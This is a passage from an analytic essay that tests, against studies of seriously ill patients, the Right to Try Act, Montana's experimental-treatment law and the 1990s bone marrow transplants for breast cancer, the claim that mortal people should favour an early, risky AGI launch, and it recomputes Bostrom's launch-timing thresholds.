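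The analysis covers 747 of the 1,144 participants. Most of the others gave answers that could not be used to measure risk preferences, such as always choosing the certain treatment. The 747 preferred gambles when health was poor and certainty when it was good, switching at a health score of 48.5. They were most cautious at perfect health. Mulligan and colleagues place cancers that have spread from the lung or bowel below the switching point. They consider the result consistent with patients' motives for joining phase I trials and with the thinking behind Right to Try, the 2018 US law that lets some patients seek unapproved drugs without FDA permission.

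The change in attitude is small, though. The curve that the researchers fitted to the answers implies the following values:

| Equal chance of | Average score | Certain score that people value equally |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or 40 | 30 | about 31 |
| 80 or 100 | 90 | about 88 |
| 20 or 100 | 60 | about 54 |

In poor health, people would give up one point out of 100 for the excitement or hope of a gamble. They became cautious again when the gamble ranged from very poor to perfect health (bottom row). That gamble is closer to the choice a dying patient faces when a drug might either cure or kill them.

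The study also partly tests prospect theory. Some participants saw the results as improvements on a score of 20, and others saw the same results as declines from 100. If the reference point matters as much as Rasiel and colleagues argue, the second group should have gambled more, but the two groups' answers barely differed. Mulligan and colleagues say this doesn't refute prospect theory, because their analysis didn't account for people overweighting or underweighting probabilities.

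None of the treatments could kill anyone, and participants knew that their health would return to 100 after a year. The study therefore shows that people gamble slightly more when they imagine being very unwell, but it did not test the effect of being near death.

### Safe bets and long shots

In a British study published in 1990, Maurice Slevin and colleagues asked people with and without cancer how large a chance of cure would make a gruelling course of chemotherapy worthwhile. The typical patient with newly diagnosed cancer would accept it for a 1% chance. Cancer specialists who prescribed such drugs wanted about 10%, while cancer nurses and members of the public wanted about 50%.

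The nurses' answer suggests that patients weren't simply ignorant of what chemotherapy is like, since nurses see its effects every day. Being ill seems to have made a small chance of cure far more valuable. But the question was about accepting a period of severe side effects, which is different from risking immediate death. The patients were also newly diagnosed, and Rasiel and colleagues would expect patients at that stage to judge outcomes against their former health.

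In other studies, patients choose between a predictable treatment and a long shot. Lakdawalla, Romley and colleagues (2012) surveyed 150 cancer patients for *How Cancer Patients Value Hope*, and 77% preferred a "hopeful gamble" to a "safe bet". According to HealthWorks Collective, the researchers gave patients two scenarios. In one, patients with advanced breast cancer could have exactly 18 months, or a treatment with a median survival of 12.9 months and a one in ten chance of living more than four years. In the other, patients with advanced melanoma could have exactly 24 months, or a treatment that left one person in five alive after 44 months.

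The drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb paid for the study and sold ixabepilone and ipilimumab, the drugs on which the researchers based the two gambles. According to Healio's *Survey*, Lakdawalla was a founding partner of a consultancy whose clients included the company. Diane Meier, who directed a centre for palliative care, told Healio that the funding made the conclusions suspect, because companies gain if the public pays for drugs without clear evidence of benefit. She also said that well-informed patients rarely choose the hopeful gamble, and that the survey ignored quality of life.

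The funding doesn't prove the result is wrong, but the design probably made patients more likely to choose the gamble. No real treatment comes with a guaranteed date of death, and some patients may have chosen the gamble mainly to avoid such a date. The study also provides little evidence about the effect of nearness to death. The sample included 20 patients with late-stage breast cancer and 20 with advanced melanoma, and many of the other 110 may have expected to live for years.

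Many healthy people also prefer long shots. In a survey of 2,000 Americans described by the USC Schaeffer Center, 52.7% chose a treatment with some hope of a very good outcome over a more predictable one with higher average survival. But when the treatment with the higher average carried a risk of a very bad outcome, 79% avoided it. So people's answers depended on whether the unlikely outcome was good or bad.

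*Quantifying Value of Hope* (Reed, Yang and colleagues, 2021) separated hope from average survival more carefully. The researchers asked 200 people with current or past cancer to choose between treatments with different chances of living ten years. When a treatment offered a larger chance of ten years, they shortened the other patients' survival to keep the average the same. They also varied the cost, which let them express patients' preferences in dollars. The middle column below assumes an average survival of two years, and the dollar values are averages over all the versions. The survival figures for the 5% and 10% chances are calculated from the two-year average. With a 20% chance, ten years for one patient in five would already bring the average to two years, leaving no time for the others, so the table gives the one month stated in ISPOR's *How Much Is Hope Worth?*, a summary of the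 study.

| Chance of living ten years | How long the other patients live | Value compared with no chance of ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 months | |
| 5% | about 19 months | $5,975 |
| 10% | about 13 months | $12,421 |
| 20% | about 1 month | negative |

Patients liked a modest chance of long survival as long as they would probably still live a year or more. They disliked a 20% chance of long survival, especially when average survival was two years. In that case the other 80% of patients would die very soon, and ISPOR reports that participants rarely chose that option. When average survival was five years, the other 80% could still expect to live 3.8 years, and participants no longer avoided the gamble.

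This experiment gives better evidence about extreme gambles than Lakdawalla's does, because it varied the size of the sacrifice. It suggests that cancer patients will pay for hope but won't usually stake nearly all their remaining time on it when the average gain is zero. However, preferences varied a great deal across the four groups the researchers identified, and one group disliked treatments more as the chance of long survival rose. Participants were 43 years old on average and some no longer had cancer, so the results may not hold for people in their last months. This research, too, had drug-industry funding, through a 2018 grant listed in the PhRMA Foundation's *Quantifying the Value of Hope in Cancer Care*.

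### Patients who want more in return

Many dying patients want a large benefit before they accept a harsh treatment. Silvestri, Pritchard and Welch (1998), in *Preferences for chemotherapy in patients with advanced non-small cell lung cancer*, interviewed 81 people with advanced lung cancer who had already had chemotherapy. They asked each patient to imagine being in the place of a woman with the same disease who would live about four months without treatment, and to say how much extra time would make chemotherapy worthwhile.

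For a treatment with mild side effects, the median answer was 4.5 months. When the side effects were severe, with a possible hospital stay and a 1% chance of death, the median rose to nine months. The typical patient would accept this second treatment, whose risk of death was about the same as in a phase I trial, only if it more than tripled the woman's remaining time. The side effects seem to have mattered more than the small chance of dying.

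The patients' answers varied widely. Some would accept severe side effects for one extra week of life, one of them because someone might discover a cure during that week. Others would refuse them even for two more years. One woman said she had lived a full life and did not want anything to spoil the time she had left.

Chemotherapy extended the lives of patients like these by about three months. When the interviewers asked them to choose between chemotherapy with that benefit and care aimed at comfort, only 22% chose chemotherapy. But 68% would take it if it greatly reduced their symptoms without extending their lives. All of them had chosen chemotherapy in real life, and only a quarter remembered a doctor discussing comfort care as an alternative.

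Silvestri and colleagues suggest that some patients had not received the treatment they would have chosen with full information. Alternatively, chemotherapy may have changed their minds. Those who remembered a poor quality of life during treatment did want more in return for having it again. Experience of chemotherapy may also explain much of the difference from Slevin's patients, who were newly diagnosed. The questions differed too, since Slevin's offered a small chance of a cure and Silvestri's offered an average gain of some months. Silvestri and colleagues acknowledge that describing the benefit as a small chance of a large gain might have produced different answers.

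Older patients tended to want more extra time before accepting severe side effects. The health stock model would predict this if they were thinking of their own lives, since an older person with four months left has usually lost a smaller share of the life they expected. Older people may also find the side effects harder to bear.

### What the remaining time is worth

Two large hospital studies suggest that most seriously ill people value their remaining time highly, even when their health is poor, although people sometimes say that dying patients have nothing to lose. Researchers in both studies asked patients how much time in excellent health would be worth as much to them as a year in their current health. *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older* (Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues, 1998) covers 414 patients. *Health values of the seriously ill* covers 1,438 patients of all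 ages with a projected death rate of 50% within six months.

| | Patients aged 80 or over | Seriously ill patients |
|---|---|---|
| A year in current health is worth, on average | 9.7 months in excellent health | 8.8 months in excellent health |
| Would give up no time at all | 41% | 35% |
| Would prefer two weeks or less in excellent health | 6% | 9% |

In the older group, 69% would give up at most one month of the year, although fewer than a third rated their quality of life as excellent or very good. The Los Angeles Times' *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say* gives the 41% figure and reports that the study excluded terminally ill people. The second study partly fills that gap, because its patients were much closer to death as a group. They were only slightly more willing to give up time.

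The question offered these patients an exchange with a certain outcome, not a gamble. But their answers bear on the explanation that dying people have less to lose, which assumes that the few months at stake are worth little compared with what they could gain. A patient who counts each of those months at nearly full value has more to lose from a fatal side effect than an observer might think.

In both studies, the relatives or friends who would make decisions for the patients tended to overestimate how much time the patients would give up. In the study of older patients, a fifth of these relatives and friends were off by at least three months in the year. An observer who concludes that a dying patient might as well gamble may be making the same mistake.

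Patients who survived also became less willing to trade time away. Tsevat thinks this is mainly because people get used to conditions they once thought they could not endure. In earlier research by Tsevat's group, people with HIV or AIDS gave stable answers to a similar question as their disease progressed. This supports Rasiel and colleagues' idea that reference points shift with time. It also suggests that coming closer to death doesn't steadily make people care less about the time they have.

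Illness can make people more careful. *What do patients with unmet medical needs want?*, a Dutch interview study, found that the burdens and risks of new drugs were a main reason patients declined them. One patient with a chronic condition said, "I have become more and more careful about my health". Most people with chronic conditions are not dying, but Clarke and Oakley would expect this attitude from someone who judges gains and losses against their current health and has no strong hope of a cure.

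### What a deadline can explain

Nearness of death can explain why a risk that would be foolish for a healthy person is sensible for a patient with six months left, who has less time to lose. This reasoning holds even for cautious people, provided the possible gain is large enough compared with the time at stake. It could also explain why a small chance of cure matters so much more to Slevin's patients than to the public.

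Nearness of death can't explain why people with the same time left to live choose so differently. Silvestri's patients all considered a woman with four months to live, and their answers ranged from one week to more than two years. Their experience of treatment, their plans for the time they had left and their feelings about side effects must have mattered at least as much as how long she had. Having little time left doesn't by itself make people want to gamble either, since Reed's participants rejected long shots that would probably have killed them within a month.

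People may still become bolder as death approaches. To find out, researchers would have to offer the same patients the same gamble, with accurate odds, several times between diagnosis and death and record whether they accepted greater risks as their time ran out, which none of these studies did.

The evidence therefore gives only limited support to the prediction that mortal people will rush towards AGI because they have little to lose. Most of it comes from people who were seriously ill or healthy people who imagined they were. A healthy 40-year-old also knows they will die, but they have decades to lose. They have lost none of the life they expected, so their relative health stock is 100%, and the health stock model gives no reason to expect them to gamble as a dying patient might.

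## What happened when access was widened

Surveys show only what dying patients say they would risk. The United States has also changed its rules to let patients have treatments before trials had shown whether they worked. A 2018 federal law was meant to give people with no other options access to experimental drugs, but very few drugs have reached anyone through it. In the 1990s, by contrast, American hospitals gave more than 30,000 women with breast cancer a harsh and dangerous treatment that trials later found did not lengthen their lives.

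### What the Right to Try Act allows

The campaign for the 2018 law drew on cases like that of Josh Hardy, a seven-year-old with cancer. In 2014 he had an infection that no antibiotic could stop, and his doctors thought an experimental antiviral drug might help. According to Bodie's *Expanded Access and Right to Try* (2021), a report for the US Congress, the manufacturer at first refused to supply the drug, and the FDA could not force it to. In other widely told stories, the FDA got the blame.

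Campaigners for wider access first went to court, but in 2007 a federal appeals court found that terminally ill patients have no constitutional right to experimental drugs. The Goldwater Institute, a libertarian think tank, later circulated a model bill that would let patients get these drugs without the FDA's permission. Forty states had passed such laws before Congress acted.

To take an experimental drug under the federal Right to Try Act, a patient must have a life-threatening disease, and a doctor must certify that the patient has exhausted the approved treatments and can't join a trial of the drug. The patient must also give the doctor written informed consent, but the Act doesn't define what that consent must contain. It exempts these treatments from the federal rules that protect people in research.

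The drug must have completed a phase I trial, but proof that it works is not required. It must also be unapproved for any use and still in active development, and the FDA must not have suspended its trials.

Treatment can begin if the manufacturer agrees to supply the drug, which the Act doesn't require it to do. The FDA no longer decides whether the evidence justifies giving the drug to this patient, and it can't ask for changes to the treatment plan. No ethics board has to approve the treatment. The Act shields manufacturers from liability, and it shields doctors unless they are reckless or grossly negligent, or deliberately cause harm. It also limits how the FDA can use these patients' results when it later reviews the drug.

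Patients could already get unapproved drugs outside a trial through the FDA's expanded access procedure. It requires a doctor to find that the drug probably poses no greater risk to the patient than the disease does. This test lets a patient with a deadlier disease take a more dangerous drug, so the FDA had accepted the dying patient's basic reasoning long before 2018. The agency must also find that enough evidence supports the treatment and that supplying the drug won't interfere with trials.

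| | Clinical trial | Expanded access | Right to Try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can have the drug | People who meet the trial's entry rules | People with a serious disease, no comparable treatment and no place in a trial | People with a life-threatening disease who have exhausted approved treatments and can't join a trial |
| How far testing must have gone | Any phase | Any phase | Phase I complete |
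| Who must give permission | Manufacturer, FDA and ethics board | Manufacturer, FDA and ethics board | Manufacturer |
| Rules on consent | Federal research rules | Federal research rules | Written consent, with no set content |

### Twenty-one drugs

Manufacturers must tell the FDA each year which drugs they have supplied under the Act. As of June 2026, the latest figures in the FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* were 12 drugs for May 2018 to the end of 2022, four for 2023 and five for 2024. The total of 21 may be slightly too high, since a drug supplied in two periods could be counted twice.

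No official count of patients exists, so any one of the 21 drugs might have gone to a single person or to hundreds. President Trump, who signed the Act, said in April 2026 that it had "saved thousands and thousands of lives". FactCheck.org examined his claim in June 2026 in *No Evidence for Trump’s Right to Try Claim*. The White House gave it no patient numbers and no evidence of lives saved, and the Goldwater Institute said privacy laws prevented it from tracking use. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a medical ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, knew of only "a handful of reported cases".

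State laws may have reached some patients who are not counted in the federal figures. The Tenth Amendment Center, which campaigns for states' powers against the federal government, says that at least 78 people in Texas received an experimental cancer treatment under the state's law. Even if that figure is right, it doesn't show how many of them benefited.

The FDA's summary also shows that the agency didn't use results from any of the 21 drugs provided under the Act when reviewing drugs for approval. It didn't use them to judge safety, and no company asked it to consider them. Unlike phase I participants, Right to Try patients have so far added almost nothing to the official evidence that could help later patients.

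### Whether the FDA was the obstacle

Critics of the Right to Try Act say it removed the wrong barrier. In fiscal years 2019 to 2023, doctors sent the FDA 17,964 expanded access requests for single patients, and it granted 17,806, or 99%. If the patients in the other 158 requests had all got a drug through Right to Try, about 30 more people a year would have been treated, far too few to save thousands of lives.

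The paperwork might still have stopped some doctors from asking. The application once took about eight hours, and a newspaper editorial in 2014 called the procedure "bureaucratic absurdity". The FDA has since shortened the form, which now takes about 45 minutes. It answers emergency requests by phone, and in the years before the Act it processed non-emergency requests in a median of four days. Requests for single patients rose from about 1,200 a year in 2010–15 to about 3,600 a year in 2019–23, though the COVID-19 pandemic probably accounts for part of the increase.

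Jeffrey Singer, a physician at the libertarian Cato Institute who supported the Act, told FactCheck.org that the Right to Try movement made more people aware of expanded access and forced the FDA to simplify the form for requesting it. The FDA proposed the shorter form in 2015 and adopted it in 2016, before the Act passed, so the timing fits the campaign in the states better than the federal law.

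The 99% figure doesn't cover patients whom companies turned away, because a request can succeed only if the manufacturer has agreed to supply the drug. Companies don't have to disclose how many requests they refuse, and the number is unknown. When a congressional watchdog surveyed 29 manufacturers for a 2019 report, 19 said they would consider requests from individuals, four said they would not, and six had yet to publish a policy.

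Companies have several reasons to refuse. Early in development they may have made only enough of the drug for their trials. Requests take up staff time that could go to completing those trials, and one chief executive who refused a request argued that a delay in approval would hurt hundreds or thousands of other patients. Very ill people also often get worse or die whatever drug they take, and a company may not be able to show that its product wasn't to blame. The Act addresses some of these worries by limiting liability and the FDA's use of bad results, but it doesn't increase the supply of a scarce drug or spare a company bad publicity.

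Large companies also have little reason to avoid an agency whose approval they will need later. Of the 19 manufacturers willing to consider requests, 13 required a regulator to review them, so those 13 would have no use for the main advantage of Right to Try, which is skipping that review.

Low use of the Right to Try Act doesn't show that few patients wanted the drugs, because treatment also required a company's agreement, and that seems to have been the limit. In a survey cited by FactCheck.org, 14% of 238 community oncologists had attempted to use Right to Try, while 46% had attempted to use expanded access. That suggests some demand, although doctors clearly preferred expanded access, the older route. Since most of the patients who might have gambled never got an offer, the record is weak evidence either way on whether being near death makes people bold.

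### Who should decide

Singer (2026), in *Patients Have a Right To Try*, now says the Act failed and accepts that its critics were right about manufacturers' reluctance. He still thinks the choice should belong to the person who bears the risk. He argues that delay is often the worst possible outcome for someone with a terminal illness, yet under the present system regulators decide what risks to tolerate on the patient's behalf.

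Singer's example is RP1, an experimental treatment for advanced melanoma. In April 2026 the FDA declined to approve it because it found too little evidence that the treatment worked and had concerns about the trial's design. Some oncologists objected that the agency was applying standards that don't suit patients with few options left. Singer would take away the FDA's power to block such drugs and let independent organisations publish competing assessments, which patients and doctors could use to decide. He would not force companies to supply the drugs.

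Opponents answer that a patient can't weigh a risk that nobody has told them about. Alison Bateman-House, who studies early access at New York University, points out that the FDA sees confidential results from other trials and expanded access patients. It can use those results to require changes to a treatment plan before the first dose. The patient's doctor may not know about them, and Singer's independent assessors would have the same problem unless companies shared their data. The American Society of Clinical Oncology opposes Right to Try laws because it thinks they remove protections without improving access.

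The critics' two main points are that the Act reduces oversight and that hardly anyone uses it. The second weakens the first a little, since a law that hardly anyone uses can't have endangered many patients. Under Singer's principle, a company would not be allowed to launch a superintelligence on its own authority, since everyone would bear the risk.

### Montana pays companies to take part

Under the federal law, companies still gain nothing by agreeing to provide experimental treatments. Montana has tried to change this. The state passed an ordinary right-to-try law in 2015, dropped the requirement that patients be terminally ill in 2023, and created a new kind of clinic, the experimental treatment centre, in 2025.

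The Montana Legislature's *SB 535* (2025) lets these centres offer treatments that have completed phase I and are still in trials, or that have a documented safety record from a qualified medical institution. Patients must consider the approved alternatives but don't have to try them first. They also need a health care provider's recommendation and must give informed consent that covers the best, worst and most likely outcomes. Companies and clinics can set their own prices, whereas expanded access lets a company charge only for the direct costs of supplying the drug. As under the federal law, no one is required to supply a treatment.

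Montana's programme opened in July 2026. Hamzelou (2026) reports in *Montana’s plan to become an experimental medical hub just pushed forward* that a company can pay $12,500 to have a review board consider a drug that has passed early tests, sometimes in as few as ten healthy people. Hamzelou expected the first clinic to open around the end of the year. By early September the board had approved its first drug, according to MATR's *First experimental drug approved under Montana’s new, controversial right-to-try law* (2026). Niklas Anzinger, the investor whose organisation launched the board, expected at least ten submissions over the following year. If companies supply those drugs, Montana, with little more than a million people, could soon offer more experimental drugs each year than manufacturers have supplied under the federal Act.

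Prices will probably vary widely. WinSanTor, which is developing a drug for nerve damage, plans to charge about $1,980 for a six-month supply, according to the PFS Foundation's *Rushing to Relieve Peripheral Neuropathy, WinSanTor Ditches FDA’s Compassionate Use Program*. Another developer would rather charge a market price. Science-Based Medicine, a website critical of the law, cites a recent median price of $218,872 for new rare-disease drugs.

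The state has added some safeguards. Duane Morris' *Montana's Draft Rules for Experimental Treatment Centers Under SB 535* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes review boards of at least four people, including a Montana doctor, an ethicist and a researcher who can interpret clinical results. Members cannot have a financial interest in the centres whose treatments they review. Centres must report harmful events to the state within five days, which the firm considers stricter than the rules for expanded access. The Electric's *Morals in medicine* (2025) reports that lawmakers also removed the bill's clause protecting providers from lawsuits. The draft rules still refer to an older state provision on immunity, however.

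Matt Kaeberlein, a longevity researcher on the first board, says in *Montana's Right-to-Try Law Enters a New Phase* that the state is seeking a middle way between the slow federal process and unregulated clinics abroad. Science-Based Medicine accepts that this board looks respectable but warns that the next one might not be. Each centre chooses its board, and other groups are free to set up their own, so a centre that dislikes one board's standards could look for a more lenient one.

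Federal law might still limit the programme. *Could States Create Their Own Pathways to Access Experimental Treatments?* (Goodwin, 2026), another law firm's analysis, says it is unclear whether the FDA will act against companies that take part, or whether federal law overrides Montana's. Congress may also widen access. *Biggs Introduces Right to Try Bill* (Rossmann, 2026) describes a June 2026 proposal for treatments that doctors design for an individual patient. It would cover people with severely debilitating or life-threatening diseases who have no approved option left.

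Montana's programme may eventually provide better evidence about humanity's position than any study of the dying. Much of its support comes from people who want to slow ageing, and Anzinger stresses that patients don't need a disease to qualify. Healthy people with decades to live will be able to risk some of that time for a chance of more. That choice is much closer to the one in Bostrom's models than a cancer patient's choice about their last few months. It will take years to learn how many people accept, and those who do will be unusually keen on longevity and able to pay.

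### Bone marrow transplants for breast cancer

A treatment from the 1990s shows what can happen when patients want something unproven and hospitals are eager to provide it. Chemotherapy kills more cancer cells at higher doses, but it also destroys the bone marrow, which makes blood cells. Doctors tried to get round this limit by freezing some of a woman's marrow, or later the blood-forming cells from her bloodstream, before giving her chemotherapy at several times the usual dose. They then put the cells back. Until her marrow recovered, she was at high risk of infection and bleeding.

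In early transplant studies, tumours shrank in most patients, and some women with advanced disease stayed well for years. But these studies had no comparison group, and doctors chose patients who were younger and fitter than average. Researchers at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston later looked at women with advanced breast cancer who had received only ordinary chemotherapy. Those who would have qualified for a transplant lived for a median of 30 months, and the others for 17. Transplant patients would therefore have appeared to do better even if the transplant had no effect.

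The treatment used approved drugs at higher doses, so the FDA did not block it. Access depended on insurers, and many refused to pay because they considered the treatment experimental. Some patients sued. Nelene Fox raised the money for a transplant herself after her insurer, Health Net, refused to cover it. In 1993, after her death, a California jury ordered the company to pay her family $89 million. The next year the federal government told its employees' health plans to cover the treatment, and several states passed similar requirements. Hospitals could now expect payment for each transplant, and many opened programmes.

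*False Hope*, a 2007 history of the episode by Richard Rettig, Peter Jacobson and colleagues, puts the number of women treated at more than 30,000. Karen Antman and colleagues reported in 1997 that the share of patients who died within 100 days of a transplant fell from 22% in 1989 to 5% in 1995. Even at the lower rate, 30,000 transplants would mean about 1,500 deaths within 100 days, though the cancer itself would have caused some of them. Doctors had learned to do the procedure more safely but still did not know whether it worked.

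These women fit the popular picture of the desperate patient much better than phase I participants do. Their decision could also be reasonable, given what their doctors believed. Suppose a woman with two years to live thought that a transplant offered a 15% chance of ten more years. That chance would add 18 months to her life expectancy. A 22% risk of early death would reduce it by about five months, and a 5% risk by about one month. The transplant would look worthwhile at either risk unless she found the side effects very hard to bear. If the real chance of extra years was zero, she would face the risk of early death and the side effects with no prospect of living longer.

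The doctors intended to treat these women and often shared their hopes, so this was not the therapeutic misconception either. Patients and experts made the same mistake about the benefit. With clearer consent forms, the women could have learned that the treatment was unproven, but nobody could have told them the true odds without a randomised trial.

### What the trials found

Researchers reported the results of the main American trials in 1999. Edward Stadtmauer and colleagues published one of these trials in 2000. They randomly assigned 199 women whose cancer had spread and had responded to initial chemotherapy to either a transplant or further ordinary treatment. After three years, 32% of the transplant group and 38% of the other group were alive, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

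William Peters and colleagues compared high-dose and lower-dose treatment in 785 women whose cancer had not visibly spread but was likely to return. Five years later, 71% of each group were alive. The high-dose treatment killed 33 women, about one in twelve of those assigned to it, and the lower-dose treatment killed none. In 2011, Donald Berry and colleagues pooled 15 trials in women at this stage and found that high-dose treatment slightly delayed the cancer's return but did not clearly lengthen life. Six trials in women with more advanced cancer also showed no clear gain in survival.

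In 1995 Werner Bezwoda, an oncologist in Johannesburg, published a trial of 90 women in which those who received high-dose treatment lived about twice as long as those who did not. For several years it was the main randomised evidence in the treatment's favour. In 1999 he announced good results from a second trial, in women with earlier-stage disease, while the other trials were failing to find a benefit.

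American researchers who hoped to repeat the second trial went to Johannesburg in early 2000 to check Bezwoda's records. The files they saw didn't match what he had presented, and they found no signed consent forms. He admitted misconduct and lost his job. Auditors who later reviewed the 1995 trial could find records for only 61 of the 90 women and concluded that its protocol was written nine years after the trial began. The journal retracted the paper in 2001.

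### Why the answer took so long

Wide access probably did more to delay the answer than the fraud that misled doctors. Peters's trial took from 1991 to 1998 to enrol its patients. A woman who joined a randomised trial had an even chance of not getting the transplant, and she had little reason to accept that if her insurer would pay for one elsewhere. Antman and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of transplant patients with advanced disease had taken part in the large national randomised trials. If one in twenty of the 30,000 women had joined a randomised trial, there would have been 1,500 participants, compared with a total of 866 in the six advanced-disease trials that Berry's group pooled.

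If the transplant worked, it made sense for each woman to avoid the trials, but together these choices kept everyone from learning that it probably didn't work. Thousands of women were willing to risk death, which was good evidence of how much they wanted to live but not of whether the treatment could help them. Juries and lawmakers who responded to that willingness decided who should pay and who should choose, but they could not determine whether the treatment worked, and they made it harder for anyone else to find out by making the treatment easy to get.

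Wider access doesn't have to draw patients away from trials. Some insurers had agreed to pay for transplants for women who joined the randomised trials, which gave the women a chance of getting the treatment and gave researchers a comparison group. The federal Right to Try Act covers only patients who can't join a trial of the drug, and in any case it has supplied too few drugs to draw many people away.

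Montana's law has no such condition. Goodwin asks whether the programme could make it harder to recruit for ordinary trials. The danger is probably greatest for rare diseases, where a trial may need a large share of all patients. The state's review boards must publish yearly summaries of safety results, but every patient in them will have received the treatment, and most will have chosen and paid for it. The summaries therefore can't show how similar people would have fared without it. Doctors also lacked this comparison when they first thought transplants were a breakthrough.

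## Whether humanity is near death, and whether waiting helps

The dying patient's reasoning depends on dying soon, not just on being mortal. A woman who considered a bone marrow transplant in the 1990s might have had two years to live, but most people alive today have decades. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, whereas a patient with a life expectancy of six months and a constant risk of dying has an 86% chance of dying within a year.

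### The launch rule for people with less time

Bostrom applies his launch rule to an average person with 40 years left. The rule gives very different answers for people with less time. As derived earlier, it is best to launch once

p ≤ (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k)

Here m₀ is one divided by the person's remaining life expectancy, and m₁ is 1/1400. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, k is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. For someone with ten years left, m₀ is 0.1, so the threshold is (0.1 − 0.0007)/(0.1 + 0.1054), or 48%.

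| Expected time left | Chance of dying during a one-year wait | Threshold if success brings 1,400 years | Threshold if success brings 60 years | Best wait if the risk starts at 80% (1,400 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 2.5% | 19% | 6% | 14 years |
| 10 years | 9.5% | 48% | 41% | 5 years |
| 1 year | 63% | 90% | 89% | none |
| 6 months | 86% | 95% | 94% | none |

People close to death have high thresholds because they will die soon, and the size of the gain hardly affects them. Waiting a year removes a tenth of the risk, but a patient with one year left will probably not survive the wait. Her threshold stays near 90% even if success brings only 60 years. For the person with 40 years left, reducing the gain to 60 years lowers the threshold from 19% to 6%.

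If the only alternative is never to launch AGI, a dying person who gives no weight to anyone else's life should accept almost any odds. For someone with six months left, even a 1% chance of living 1,400 years is worth 14 years on average. The cartoon villain Yudkowsky and Soares describe could be reasoning this way.

### A risk of dying that rises with age

A constant annual risk of death may be a reasonable assumption for a patient who is already very ill, but it is wrong for young people. The 2.5% annual risk in Bostrom's model is about 35 times the death rate for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries.

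These young adults risk very little by waiting. A successful launch couldn't make them much safer in the near future, because Bostrom assumes it would give everyone roughly the hazard these young adults already have. When m₀ is no higher than m₁, the threshold is zero or below. A healthy 20-year-old should therefore want to wait for as long as safety keeps improving, until ageing raises her risk of dying.

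Suppose a person's hazard is 0.07% at age 25 and doubles every nine years, roughly as in rich countries. The launch rule still works if m₀ is the hazard at the time of the decision. The table compares the results with those for a constant hazard that gives the same life expectancy. The catastrophe probability starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| Age now | Expected years left | Best wait and risk at launch, constant hazard | Best wait and risk at launch, rising hazard |
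|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 54 | 12 years, 14% | 25 years, 4% |
| 50 | 31 | 7 years, 23% | 14 years, 11% |
| 75 | 13 | 2 years, 42% | 5 years, 30% |

Assuming that the risk of death stays constant as people age makes an early launch look better than it should at all three ages. The error matters most for the 25-year-old, who has a 95% chance of surviving the 25-year wait.

### Old and young want different dates

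No single launch date suits all these people. An immediate launch at 50% risk gives both the 25-year-old and a patient with one year left a life expectancy of 700 years. Waiting 25 years, which is best for the 25-year-old, raises hers to about 1,300 years but reduces the patient's to about one.

Bostrom accepts that this conflict exists. He thinks, other things being equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. Someone whose life is going badly loses less if the launch fails and gains more if it succeeds. He adds that people may not ask for what is in their interest, since they may disagree about how dangerous AGI is or misjudge what they stand to gain.

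The conflict might also lead to endless delay. If the people in charge are never very old or very sick, they may prefer to wait for decades. By then a new group with its own reasons to wait will have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he worries more about it if one developer or an international body controls the timing.

### Extra weight for the worse-off

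Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that this view favours launching AGI earlier, because the worse-off have more to gain from AGI and less to lose, and those who are old or sick can't wait for better odds.

In an example with two people, one with 40 years left and one with ten, the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. If a planner counts their years equally, the best wait is 3.4 years and the risk at launch is 35%. If the planner gives double weight to the years of the person with ten left, the best wait is two years and the risk is 40%.

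The effect on the launch date depends on who counts as worse off. Bostrom considers four ways to judge this by length of life:

| What makes a person better off | Who counts as worse off | Effect of the extra weight |
|---|---|---|
| More years still to live | The old and the sick | Earlier launch |
| More years already lived | The young | Pull towards a later launch |
| A longer life in total | In rich countries, people around 80 most of all | Earlier launch in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
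| Having reached about 70 | The young | Much later launch |

People around 80 are worst off in total length of life, because centenarians have already lived longer and children can expect to benefit from decades of medical progress. Poor countries are harder to judge because many children there die young. Their populations are younger than those of rich countries, but Bostrom thinks people there still have fewer years left on average, which adds to the case for developing AGI quickly.

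He rejects the idea that years already lived make a person better off in the relevant sense. In his example, a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a genetic disease that will kill them at 30, and a single dose of a therapy would let one of them live to 50. He doesn't think the 10-year-old has the stronger claim to the dose just because the child has lived less time.

The last row of the table shows what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view. It holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living much longer than that adds little because the person has already had a full life. On this view, a successful launch is worth less because most of the extra years would come after 70, though better quality of life would still count. A failed launch would deprive the young of a normal life, while the old would have little to lose.

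Bostrom thinks this view confuses old age with the things that usually come with it today, such as illness, loneliness and dependence. If AI restored people's health and kept their friends alive too, he sees no reason why a year of life should lose its value at 70. He also cites the finding that most hospital patients over 80 would give up little of their remaining life for better health.

That is a good reply to anyone who thinks life after 70 is worth little, but a weaker one to someone who agrees that an 80-year-old would gain a great deal from another century and still thinks a child has a stronger claim to reach adulthood. Bostrom also judges who is worse off by how people would fare without AGI. If a launch killed everyone, the children who died would have had the shortest lives, so a planner who gives extra weight to the people whose lives actually turn out worst would have a reason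 to wait longer.

### Calling ageing a disease

The surgery comparison describes ordinary ageing as a fatal condition, which may make people more willing to take risks without changing any of the odds. This is an inference from prospect theory, in which people judge gains and losses from a reference point. None of the studies described earlier tested it on choices about AI.

A healthy person who expects 40 more years will probably see extinction as a loss and extra centuries as a gain. If she comes to see ageing as a disease and 1,400 years as what good health would give her, 40 years starts to look like a loss of 1,360. Suppose again that gains and losses feel as large as the square root of the number of years. The gamble then appeals to her up to an extinction risk of about 85% if she measures from 40 years, and up to about 99% if she measures from 1,400.

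This is a reason to be careful with polls that describe ageing as a disease before asking people what risk they would take to cure it. It isn't an objection to Bostrom's calculations, because they don't use a reference point.

### Whether other treatments remain

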